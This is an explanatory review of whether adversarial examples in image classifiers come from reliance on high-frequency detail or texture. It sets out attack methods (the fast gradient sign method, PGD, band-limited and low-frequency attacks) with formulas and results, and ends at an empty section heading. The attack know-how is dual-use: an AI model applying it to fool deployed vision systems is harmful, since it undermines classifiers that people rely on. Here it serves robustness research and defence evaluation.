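# Frequency and texture explanations of adversarial sensitivity in image classifiers

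## The explanation and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers in the research literature are neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of labelled pictures. They do well on new pictures of the same sort, but anyone with access to a network's internals can compute a change to a picture that people do not notice and that makes the network return a wrong label, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported this effect in several networks and gave the altered pictures their current name, adversarial examples.

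Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial sensitivity. One popular explanation is that networks rely on fine detail and surface texture that human vision largely ignores, so an attacker can change that detail without anyone noticing. This suggests fixing the problem by making the network rely less on fine detail. Testing the explanation on a particular network requires defining "small", "fine detail", "texture" and "fooled", and the results depend on those definitions.

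### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network misclassify it. In a typical case from *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016), the network OverFeat correctly labelled a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with a probability of 0.99. The researchers then shifted the photograph's colour values by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. OverFeat labelled the result "rock crab" with a probability of 0.93 and gave "agama" a probability of 0.00006.

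The direction of such a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes computed to fool the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, did so every time.

Without a limit on the size of the change, an attacker could turn any image into any other, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow. They measure the change by its L∞ or L2 size. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

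To find a harmful perturbation within the budget, an attacker usually follows the network's gradient. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and its gradient shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on this, the fast gradient sign method:

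x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's learned weights. The method changes every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. Dziugaite and colleagues used it on the agama image.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that it is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and it has become the standard one. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, takes a step of size α along the sign of the gradient, moves any value outside the budget back to its edge, and repeats with a new gradient.

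Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations of 8/255 on small colour photographs, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Later methods may do better than these 2017 figures, but the differences between them show that a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The worst form of this problem is gradient masking, a defect that hides useful gradients from the attack, so that a network looks robust when a better attack would break it.

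Standard training is ordinary training on unperturbed images. Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images at every step and teaches the network to label the results correctly. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any perturbation inside the budget and E is the average over pictures and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the trainer's. The protection has a price. Standard training gave the same kind of network 95.2% on unaltered pictures, about eight points more.

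### The two datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets, and results from one often don't hold on the other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32×32 pixels. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers normally crop its images to 224×224 pixels.

An ImageNet image has 150,528 values across its three colour channels, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so the same L∞ budget allows a perturbation seven times as long in L2 norm. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, used the customary budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They found that perturbations against networks with standard training have different frequencies in the two datasets, and they attribute much of the confusion in the field to experiments that used only CIFAR-10.

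### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image, usually measured in cycles per image. A gradual change from bright sky to dark ground is low frequency, while fur, gravel and pixel-sized speckle are high frequency. An octave is a doubling of frequency. The finest wave an image can show is one bright pixel followed by one dark pixel, so the limit along each side is 16 cycles on CIFAR-10 and 112 on ImageNet. The meaning of "high frequency" therefore depends on image size. If a CIFAR-10 image were stretched to the size of an ImageNet image, its finest possible wave would be 14 pixels long, which is too long to count as fine detail there.

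The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For an image X of N×N pixels it computes, for each pair of frequencies u and v,

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

where m and n run over the rows and columns. Each F(u, v) describes one wave that completes u cycles down the image and v cycles across it. Its magnitude is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the peaks lie. The amplitude spectrum and the phase spectrum list these for every wave, and together they are enough to rebuild the image exactly.

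In a dark picture 32 pixels square with a bright vertical stripe 16 pixels wide down the middle, the strongest wave has one cycle across the picture. It is bright in the centre and dark at both sides, and carries about 81% of the variation in brightness. Waves of three cycles (with about a third of its amplitude), five cycles (about a fifth) and so on up to fifteen add the rest and sharpen the edges of the stripe. Sliding the stripe four pixels to the right changes only the phases of the waves, not their amplitudes. Low-pass filtering keeps only the low frequencies. If it keeps just the one-cycle wave, the stripe becomes a soft glow with no edges. High-pass filtering keeps only the high frequencies. If it removes everything up to eight cycles, the picture becomes flat grey with thin ripples along the two edges of the stripe.

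Experimenters choose the cutoff between low and high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) sets to zero all frequencies outside a square of a chosen width on the frequency map. Two studies that both use high-pass filtering may therefore keep quite different parts of the image.

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, is closely related to the Fourier transform. It builds the image from cosine waves at fixed positions, so each wave needs only one number, positive or negative, and no separate phase. Standard JPEG compression applies the DCT to blocks of 8×8 pixels, which gives 64 waves per block. Maiya and colleagues number these from coarse to fine and call 0 to 32 low-frequency and 33 to 63 high-frequency. The number of cycles per image that a block frequency corresponds to depends on the image size. The slowest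 wave in a block, apart from the constant one, takes 16 pixels to complete a cycle, which makes 2 cycles across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but 14 across a 224-pixel ImageNet image.

Natural images hold most of their energy, meaning squared amplitude, at low frequencies, which are slow changes in brightness across the image. This is because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same wall, face or patch of sky and have similar brightness. Yin and colleagues averaged the amplitude spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found this concentration, so they use "high" and "low" only as relative terms. Random pixel noise has equal strength at every frequency on average, yet they count it as high-frequency damage because photographs have so little energy there. There are also more high frequencies than low ones. Of the 1,024 positions on the frequency map of a 32×32 image,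 only 289 lie at eight cycles or fewer in both directions, so a perturbation that favours no frequency would still put 72% of its energy outside that region.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. One patch of elephant skin looks much like the next. By shape they mean the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline. They filled the shape of a cat with elephant skin, and ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, answered "Indian elephant", while people still see a cat. (A network's shape bias is the share of such conflicting pictures that it answers by shape, among those it answers by either cue.)

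Texture and high frequency overlap, since skin, fur and bark consist largely of fine detail, but they are not the same thing. Geirhos and colleagues also count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, because the bottles repeat. Four bottles across the picture make a pattern with a basic rhythm of four cycles per image, which is a low frequency. High frequencies also carry shape, since the edges of the bright stripe are pure shape and depend on the finest waves in the picture. A low-pass filter therefore removes both fine texture and sharp contours but leaves coarse texture.

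In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This made texture useless as a cue and pushed the network towards shape. The retrained network handled almost every kind of image damage they tried better than the original, but low-pass filtering hurt it more. They suggest that the paintings had added a good deal of high-frequency content, so the retraining may have reduced the network's reliance on texture without reducing its reliance on high frequencies.

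### Where the explanation came from

Maiya and colleagues trace the frequency explanation to the reasoning that people cannot see the perturbations and are poor at seeing very fine detail, so the perturbations must be fine detail. Early defences seemed to confirm this. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) reported that replacing each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, a mild blur, raised accuracy on detected adversarial examples from almost zero to 73.0%.

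JPEG compression looked like an even better tool. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) explain in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* that JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution, applies the DCT to blocks and then rounds the results, most heavily at the high frequencies, which matter least to human viewers. They reasoned that a method designed to discard what people do not notice should also discard adversarial perturbations. After the agama image was compressed, OverFeat again gave "agama" a probability of 0.96. Over the whole ImageNet validation set, Dziugaite and colleagues measured 58% accuracy on clean images, 23% after perturbations of 1/255 and 48% after compressing the perturbed images. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed the gain mainly to the suppression of high-frequency content.

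This evidence was weaker than it looked. Compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26% at perturbations of 5/255, and from 9% to 17% at 10/255. Dziugaite and colleagues started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the set of images JPEG can produce and that compression pushes them back onto it, rather than from frequency, and they wrote that they did not yet understand why compression worked. Das and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, compression cut the success of one attack most steeply at quality 100, which discards almost nothing in the frequency domain. They guessed that the loss of colour resolution was responsible. That loss is also a kind of low-pass filter, but it acts only on colour and leaves the fine pattern of brightness almost untouched.

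Another weakness these tests shared is that the attacker did not know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that an attacker who computes the perturbation through the blur needs no larger change than without the blur. Maiya and colleagues call the whole inference a case of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, or mistaking what came before for the cause. The inference has persisted nonetheless. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) states as background that networks, unlike humans, rely heavily on high-frequency features and that this makes them vulnerable to attack. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents much the same claim as an established finding.

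### Three claims that need separate tests

The explanation combines three claims, about where perturbations lie, what networks rely on, and what would make them robust. Each could be true while the others are false, but *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) defends versions of all three.

The location claim is that adversarial perturbations lie at high frequencies. One way to check it is to compute perturbations, take their Fourier transform and measure how much energy falls at each frequency. The result depends on the attack, the perturbation budget, the dataset and the baseline. For example, a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies looks high-frequency compared with a photograph, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Even a clear result describes only the perturbations that one attack found and does not rule out equally harmful ones at other frequencies.

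The reliance claim is that networks draw accuracy from high-frequency or texture cues that people barely use. The frequency and texture versions need separate experiments, for the reasons above, and both need data on people as well as networks. The claim is plausible because standard training rewards any cue that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. But a network can also depend on coarse cues, and an attacker may target either kind.

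The robustness claim, that reducing the reliance makes a network hard to fool, is the one with practical consequences. It is a causal claim, so a correlation across networks cannot settle it. Testing it requires changing the reliance and then measuring robust accuracy under an attack that can use every frequency within the budget. Better results on common corruptions, which are non-adversarial damage such as noise, blur or fog, do not establish the claim because these corruptions are not found by searching for the worst case.

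Goodfellow and colleagues offered a rival explanation under which the robustness claim could fail even if the other two held. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies n pixel values by weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. Each change is invisible, but thousands of them add up because they all shift the output in the same direction. The formula does not include frequency. Training the classifier to put its weight on low frequencies would make its weights smoother, but the attacker would still match the changes to the signs of those weights.

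## Measuring the frequency content of adversarial perturbations

The claim that adversarial perturbations lie at high frequencies looks like the easiest of the three to check, because the measurement is simple. The results are harder to interpret, since the usual plots exaggerate high frequencies and the standard L∞ attack adds high-frequency content that has little to do with the network.

### From attack to spectrum

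The researcher attacks a set of test images, usually with PGD, and subtracts each clean image from its attacked version. The difference is the perturbation, δ. Its Fourier transform gives the amplitude of every wave in it, and averaging these amplitudes over many images gives the spectrum:

S(u, v) = average over images of |F_δ(u, v)|

The researcher transforms the perturbations before averaging them, because waves with different phases would otherwise cancel and little would remain.

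The result is a map with one value for each pair of frequencies. Researchers usually place the lowest frequencies at the centre, so coarse blotches appear as a bright spot in the middle and fine speckle brightens the edges and corners. To get a curve instead, they group the positions into rings around the centre and add up or average the values in each ring.

Yin and colleagues plotted amplitudes and counted only the images that the network got wrong after the attack. An adversarially trained network may still classify half the attacked images correctly, in which case this rule drops about half the test set. Other researchers plot energy, the square of amplitude, which exaggerates the differences between frequencies. Averaging can also hide differences between images. If an attack made coarse changes to half the images and fine changes to the other half, the average spectrum would look broad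 even though no single perturbation had a broad spectrum.

### What a flat spectrum looks like

A flat spectrum has equal energy at every position, so on a 32×32 map, 75% of its energy lies outside the central 16×16 block. A researcher who reported only that percentage would seem to have found a strong lean towards high frequencies.

The same problem arises with other cutoffs, although the number changes. Yin and colleagues scored common corruptions by the share of their energy that passes a high-pass filter 27 positions wide. That filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 positions, so noise with equal energy at every position would score 71%.

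Curves of energy by radius have the same problem, because outer rings contain more positions than inner ones. On a 224×224 ImageNet map, the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image covers about 7,400 positions and the octave from 56 to 112 covers about 29,600. If the researcher sums the energy in each ring, the curve rises even when the spectrum is flat. It also rises when the spectrum leans towards low frequencies, as long as the energy per position falls more slowly than one over the radius. Averaging within each ring removes the effect.

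Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, attacked eleven ImageNet networks, seven of which they had trained to match recordings from the human visual cortex. In all eleven, the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest, which the paper links to earlier findings that standard networks exploit fine detail. But the paper describes the curve as a sum over each ring of frequencies, and a flat spectrum summed that way would also rise, because the rings get larger as frequency increases. The rise would be evidence that the perturbations favour high frequencies only if the curve showed averages. The differences between networks are safer to interpret, because ring size affects all of them equally. For each of the seven cortex-matched networks, the top octave contained a smaller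 share of the perturbation's power than it did for the ordinary network.

*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) used a flat spectrum as an argument for filtering. It measured the energy inside central squares of increasing size on the frequency map for 5,000 images. Clean images had most of their energy near the centre, while the energy of PGD perturbations was "nearly uniform". The paper concluded that suppressing high frequencies would remove much of the attack and little of the image. If the perturbation's spectrum is flat, keeping only the central 16×16 block removes three quarters of its energy but only halves its L2 norm. An attacker who knows about the filter can also put the whole perturbation budget inside the block.

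*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* argued on theoretical grounds that an attacker who wants a small change to the pixels should use high frequencies. It compared perturbations with the same energy in the frequency domain and derived a lower bound on the pixel change that increases only with low-frequency energy. However, the bound does not determine the actual size of the change. By Parseval's theorem, a perturbation's total energy is the same in the frequency domain as in the pixels, up to a constant, so perturbations with equal spectral energy have equal L2 size whatever their frequencies. An L2 budget therefore gives the attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

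### What the sign step adds

Each step of an L∞ attack replaces the gradient with its sign. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that this reduces every gradient value to 0, +1 or −1, so an attack on a two-pixel image could move in only eight directions. Taking the sign also changes the gradient's frequency content.

Suppose the gradient is a pure cosine. Its sign is +1 wherever the cosine is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, which makes a square wave, the same pattern as the bright stripe described earlier. A square wave is a sum of cosines:

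sign(cos x) = (4/π) · (cos x − (cos 3x)/3 + (cos 5x)/5 − …)

As with the stripe, the first term carries about 81% of the energy. The other 19% is in waves at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the first term's frequency, and about half of it is in the wave at three times that frequency. The gradient contained none of these higher-frequency waves, so finding them in the perturbation is not evidence that the network is sensitive to them.

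Real gradients mix many waves, and the sign step also amplifies faint speckle in them, because it moves a pixel where the gradient is close to zero just as far as one where it is large. Maiya and colleagues encountered this when they tried to confine attacks to chosen frequencies. Under an L∞ budget, the sign step leaked some low-frequency content into the high frequencies. Under an L2 budget, the attack only rescales the gradient, so the perturbation stayed within the chosen range.

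The number of attack steps also matters. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) attacked the network SqueezeNet on a single photograph of peppers with a budget of 16/255 and measured how sharply brightness changed between neighbouring pixels. The one-step sign attack raised this measure to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, while PGD, which takes several steps, raised it to only 1.9–2.2 times. Some of the gap may come from the size of the perturbations rather than their frequency, because PGD steps in opposite directions partly cancel. One photograph is very little evidence, but it shows that two standard attacks can change the same image quite differently with the same network and budget.

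The simplest way to check the effect of the sign step is to repeat the measurement with an L2 attack. Maiya and colleagues did this and saw no change in the pattern. Shao and colleagues also found very similar curves for L2 PGD, L∞ PGD and the one-step attack. The sign step is therefore unlikely to explain the main results on its own. Shao and colleagues' result is weaker evidence, however, because the curves would look alike under almost any attack if ring size produces most of the rise.

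### Results across datasets

Yin and colleagues applied PGD to every CIFAR-10 test image. For a network with standard training, the perturbations spread almost evenly over all frequencies, so they leaned towards high frequencies only in comparison with photographs. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations leaned towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

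Maiya and colleagues measured a slightly different quantity, which they call perturbation gradients. They computed how the network's highest class score on an attacked image changes with each value of the perturbation, then applied the DCT and averaged over the validation set. The result shows which frequencies the score is most sensitive to at the attacked image. They argue that it is proportional to the DCT of the perturbation. That can hold at best for a single L2 step, because taking the sign or summing several steps breaks the proportionality. In one respect the gradient is the better measure, because it excludes the frequency components that the sign step adds.

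On CIFAR-10, the perturbation gradients of networks with standard training were skewed towards high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 64×64 images, they were at low to middle frequencies under standard training, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The pattern also held for VGG-16, which has a different network design. To check whether image size alone produced the difference between datasets, Maiya and colleagues trained new networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. They again attributed the difference to the dataset.

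The two groups' CIFAR-10 results do not quite match, since one found an even spread across frequencies and the other a lean towards high frequencies. Part of the reason may be that a gradient differs from a finished perturbation, and the networks also differed. The plotting method may also contribute, because Maiya and colleagues used histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness levels evenly over the picture. The resulting maps show how frequencies rank but not how much they differ, so a slight lean can look as marked as a strong one.

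On ImageNet, gradients can be concentrated at low-to-middle frequencies even though the curves of Shao and colleagues rise with frequency. A spectrum that leans gently towards low frequencies still rises when summed over rings. The two papers also use "middle" on different scales. In an 8×8 block, the wave numbered 4 along one side is roughly the middle of the range and completes a cycle every four pixels. That makes 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image, which is where the top octave of Shao and colleagues begins.

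Newer networks show a similar pattern. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) ran 20 steps of PGD against a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that relates 16×16-pixel patches of an image to one another. With standard training on ImageNet, it relied less on high frequencies than the standard network they tested on CIFAR-10. It also relied more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and a simple classifier built on the internal features of an image generator. The researchers scaled each map to run from 0 to 1. This makes the shapes comparable but not the amounts, because one strong peak makes everything else in its map look faint. They also used the customary limits on perturbation size, which differ between the two datasets.

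Together, these spectra do not support the location claim as a general rule. The strongest evidence for it comes from CIFAR-10 with standard training, and even there the perturbations themselves had nearly flat spectra. On ImageNet, which is closer to practical use, the energy seems to lie at lower frequencies, though the evidence comes from a few networks and from plots that use different scales.

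### What one attack can reveal

All the spectra so far came from attacks that change pixels directly. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a compact code and decodes the code back into a picture. The attack adjusts the code until the decoded picture fools a classifier. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth changes in the picture, and the attack also blurs the change to the code every ten steps.

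In spectra averaged over 100 images, the new attack's perturbations were mostly at low frequencies, while those of pixel attacks extended to much higher frequencies. When the researchers computed the attacks on ResNet-50, the new attack and two of the pixel attacks fooled the network on every image. Attacks with different spectra can therefore succeed on the same network, so the spectrum of one attack's perturbations cannot show where all of a network's weaknesses lie.

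The comparison is not quite like for like, because the new attack penalises changes beyond 16/255 but does not forbid them. Its reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255, which is impossible under a strict budget of 16/255. Encoding and decoding a picture with no attack already changes it by about 13/255 on the same measure. The researchers subtracted the original picture, not the decoded one, so their spectrum mixes the attack with the generator's own errors. They also note that the decoder can rule out effective perturbations that need fine detail. The lean towards low frequencies comes largely from the decoder and the blurring.

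Tools that detect attacks by their spectrum depend on which frequencies the attacker uses. Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the adversary constructs them, and that this had already led to many false claims about detection. *FeatureLens* (2025), a more recent detector, still starts from the premise that perturbations amplify high frequencies, and its 51 measurements include the shares of energy in low, middle and high bands. A mostly low-frequency attack need not raise the high-frequency share, so detection would have to rest on the other measurements.

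A perturbation's spectrum gives some information about the network it was made to attack. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 in three ways: on ordinary images, with adversarial training, and on images from which a low-pass filter had removed everything outside the central 16×16 block of the spectrum. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and averaged the perturbations' spectra over 2,000 test images. For the network trained on filtered CIFAR-10 images, most of the energy fell inside a visible square at the centre of the averaged spectrum, so the attack had concentrated on the frequencies that the network had learned to use.

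A band with more energy does not necessarily do more harm. The same researchers split finished perturbations into low and high parts, added each part back to the clean images and measured accuracy. Against standard networks on CIFAR-10, the high part did more damage than a low part covering the same number of frequencies. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on TinyImageNet, the low part did more. This test cannot show how well the attack would have worked if it had used its whole perturbation budget in one band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD on models that combine vision and language succeeded on 79% of samples when restricted to low frequencies, 82% when restricted to high frequencies and 81% without restriction.

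The shape of a perturbation's spectrum does not show how robust the network is. On CIFAR-10, perturbations leaned towards low frequencies both for a network trained on filtered images and for an adversarially trained network. Under the same PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the first network kept 0.05% accuracy and the second kept 51.69%.

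## Attacking one frequency range at a time

To measure how much harm a range of frequencies can do, researchers restrict the perturbation to that range and record how often the network fails. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate after adding a wave of one frequency, chosen without reference to the network. A band-limited attack searches for the most harmful perturbation within a chosen range. The two methods can produce different results for the same network, because random noise has to be much larger than a computed perturbation to do the same damage.

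### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues build their heat maps from basis images. For each position (i, j) on the frequency map, the basis image U is a single wave. Its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at (i, j) and at the mirror position that a real-valued wave also occupies. They scale U to an L2 norm of 1, which for most positions on an N×N image gives

U(m, n) = (√2/N) · cos(2π(im + jn)/N + φ)

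where φ sets where the peaks lie. They then perturb an image X as

X̃ = X + r · v · U

where v is the norm of the added wave and r is a sign, +1 or −1, picked at random. They perturb each colour channel independently. Repeating this over many test images gives an error rate for the position (i, j), and the heat map shows these error rates as colours, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 1,000 test images and v = 4, and the ImageNet tests used the whole validation set and v = 15.7. On both datasets, the network with standard training was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training changes the map a great deal, as a later section describes. Some of these waves pushed the error on ImageNet above 90% while leaving the content of the pictures intact, so an attacker could succeed in one try without knowing anything about the network.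 Maiya and colleagues credit Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) with the first study of how sensitive networks are to individual Fourier waves.

These waves are large. A norm of 4 over the 1,024 pixels of one CIFAR-10 channel is a root-mean-square change of 4/32, or 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 32/255, four times the usual attack budget of 8/255, and the wave peaks at about 45/255. On ImageNet, a norm of 15.7 is about 18/255 per pixel, against a usual budget of 4/255. A high error rate on the map therefore doesn't mean that the network fails under invisible changes at that frequency.

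A low error rate on images perturbed by single waves also doesn't guarantee robustness to computed perturbations. Suppose a network behaved like a linear function of one 32×32 channel, and its gradient had equal energy in all 1,024 basis images. The gradient's component along any single wave would be only 1/32 of its length, while a computed perturbation could align with the whole gradient. A wave of norm 4 would then shift the output only as much as a computed perturbation of norm 0.125, which is about 1/255 per pixel. An attack with the usual 8/255 could shift it about eight times as far. Real networks are not linear, but they have a similar gap between the effect of one random wave and that of a coordinated sum of waves.

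Yin and colleagues also show only the central 63×63 square of the ImageNet map. This covers frequencies up to 31 cycles per image out of a possible 112, or about 8% of all positions. "All but the lowest frequencies" therefore applies only within this square, and the map leaves out the frequencies that carry the finest detail in the image.

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, applied the same noise with v = 4 to a second dataset, SVHN, which contains 32×32 photographs of house numbers. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly without the noise. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, but the SVHN network was sensitive only to low ones. They link this to the images, since SVHN pictures have a narrower spectrum concentrated at low frequencies. The two networks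 also had different designs, so the data may not be the whole reason. Even so, standard training does not always produce sensitivity to high-frequency noise.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on low-pass filtered images. The more the filter removed, the less sensitive the network became to high-frequency noise. They pointed out that this reduced sensitivity would be useless if adversarial perturbations could use other frequencies. Noise tests cannot show whether they can, because the noise doesn't adapt to the network.

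### Confining an attack to a band

A band-limited attack is PGD with one change. Before each step, the attacker transforms the gradient, deletes the frequencies outside the chosen range and transforms the result back:

g_M = D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇ₓL) )

D is the discrete cosine transform and D⁻¹ is its inverse. M is a mask with 1 at each allowed frequency and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The attacker moves by α · g_M/‖g_M‖₂ with an L2 budget and by α · sign(g_M) with an L∞ budget.

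Filtering the perturbation after the sign step removes the frequencies that step added outside the band, but it can push pixels over the budget. For example, a square wave of height ε, filtered down to its first cosine, has peaks of 1.27ε. Clipping those peaks to ε adds higher frequencies again. An L∞ attack therefore either includes slight perturbations outside its band or uses less than the full budget.

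Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested how little of the spectrum an attacker needs on ImageNet. They restricted perturbations to the lowest-frequency cosine waves in each colour channel and first tried random noise of fixed length. The noise fooled ResNet-50 most often when they kept about one eighth of the waves in each direction, and least often when they kept them all. They then ran a worst-case test with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. The table converts their reported mean squared errors into root-mean-square changes per pixel.

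| Waves kept in each channel | Values the attacker controls | Average change per pixel | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 (all) | 150,528 | 1.3/255 | 100% |
| 28×28 | 2,352 | 2.1/255 | 100% |
| 14×14 | 588 | 3.2/255 | 95.5% |
| 7×7 | 147 | 3.2/255 | 56.0% |

The 28×28 block contains only waves of up to about 14 cycles per image, and it has one sixty-fourth of the dimensions. If the network were roughly linear and equally sensitive to every wave, an attacker confined to the block would need a perturbation eight times as long as an unrestricted one. The measured factor was about 1.6, which under the same linear approximation means that the block holds about 40% of the gradient's energy. This agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding of low-to-middle frequencies in the gradients of ImageNet networks.

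Guo and colleagues' result with a 28×28 block also fits Yin and colleagues' heat map better than it first seems to. Yin and colleagues found the lowest frequencies harmless, but three quarters of the waves in a 28×28 block complete at least seven cycles horizontally or vertically, so noise spread over the block mostly falls outside the harmless centre of the map. When Guo and colleagues shrank the block to 7×7, which limited the waves to about three cycles in each direction, the attack failed on 44% of the images.

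The practical aim was to help attackers who can only submit images and see the network's answers. The boundary attack, for instance, starts from a heavily distorted image that the network misclassifies. It moves towards the original by random steps, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. Drawing the steps from low frequencies made more of them succeed and cut the typical number of queries by a factor of four, to about 1,000.

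*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether low-frequency attacks do better only because they search a smaller space. It compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies on 1,000 ImageNet images of 299×299 pixels, mostly with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The main low-frequency setting kept 128×128 of the 299×299 frequencies, about 18%. The low-frequency attack beat the other three, including the random selection, in every setting, so the smaller search space did not explain its advantage.

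The low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted attack against NASNet, a network with standard training. Against an adversarially trained network, it did better when the attacker had a single step or had to force a particular wrong label, and about equally well with ten steps and any wrong label allowed. The comparison changed because the unrestricted attack was much weaker against the adversarially trained network, while the low-frequency attack was about as successful against both networks.

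Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed perturbations on one network and tested them on another. Low-frequency perturbations had a large advantage against defended networks but none when both networks were undefended. The researchers concluded that the defences they tested relied on adversarial perturbations being high-frequency. They saw no such effect on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies.

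The perturbation budget complicates their conclusion. They found that people can see low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, the limit in the competition whose defences they tested. Maiya and colleagues reported that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger datasets, but they used a budget of 4/255 for those datasets. Both findings can be right, so a defender can't assume that low-frequency attacks are visible. However, some of the successes at 16/255 may come from changes that a person would notice.

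Maiya and colleagues also attacked one frequency at a time, using each of the 64 waves in an 8×8 block. They used a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that choose their own step sizes. Against CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, attacks at higher frequencies succeeded more often, but adversarial training reversed this trend. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the overall trend across frequencies was the same for both kinds of training.

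The number of values an attacker can adjust in a single-frequency attack depends on the image size. A CIFAR-10 channel has 16 blocks and an ImageNet channel has 784, so an attacker who controls one wave per block in each of the three channels can adjust 48 values on a CIFAR-10 image and 2,352 on an ImageNet image. A single block frequency can also produce many frequencies across the whole image. The coarsest block frequency is constant within each block but can differ from block to block, so an attacker can use it to draw patterns of up to 14 cycles across an ImageNet image, with sharp edges where the blocks meet.

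Bernhard and colleagues concluded that perturbations confined to high frequencies are inefficient. They trained networks on high-pass filtered images, computed perturbations on those networks and tested them on ordinary networks. The stricter the filter, the less well the perturbations transferred, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. However, Maiya and colleagues found high frequencies the most effective in direct attacks on CIFAR-10, so Bernhard's conclusion is best supported for attackers who must work from a substitute network.

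### Results on newer models

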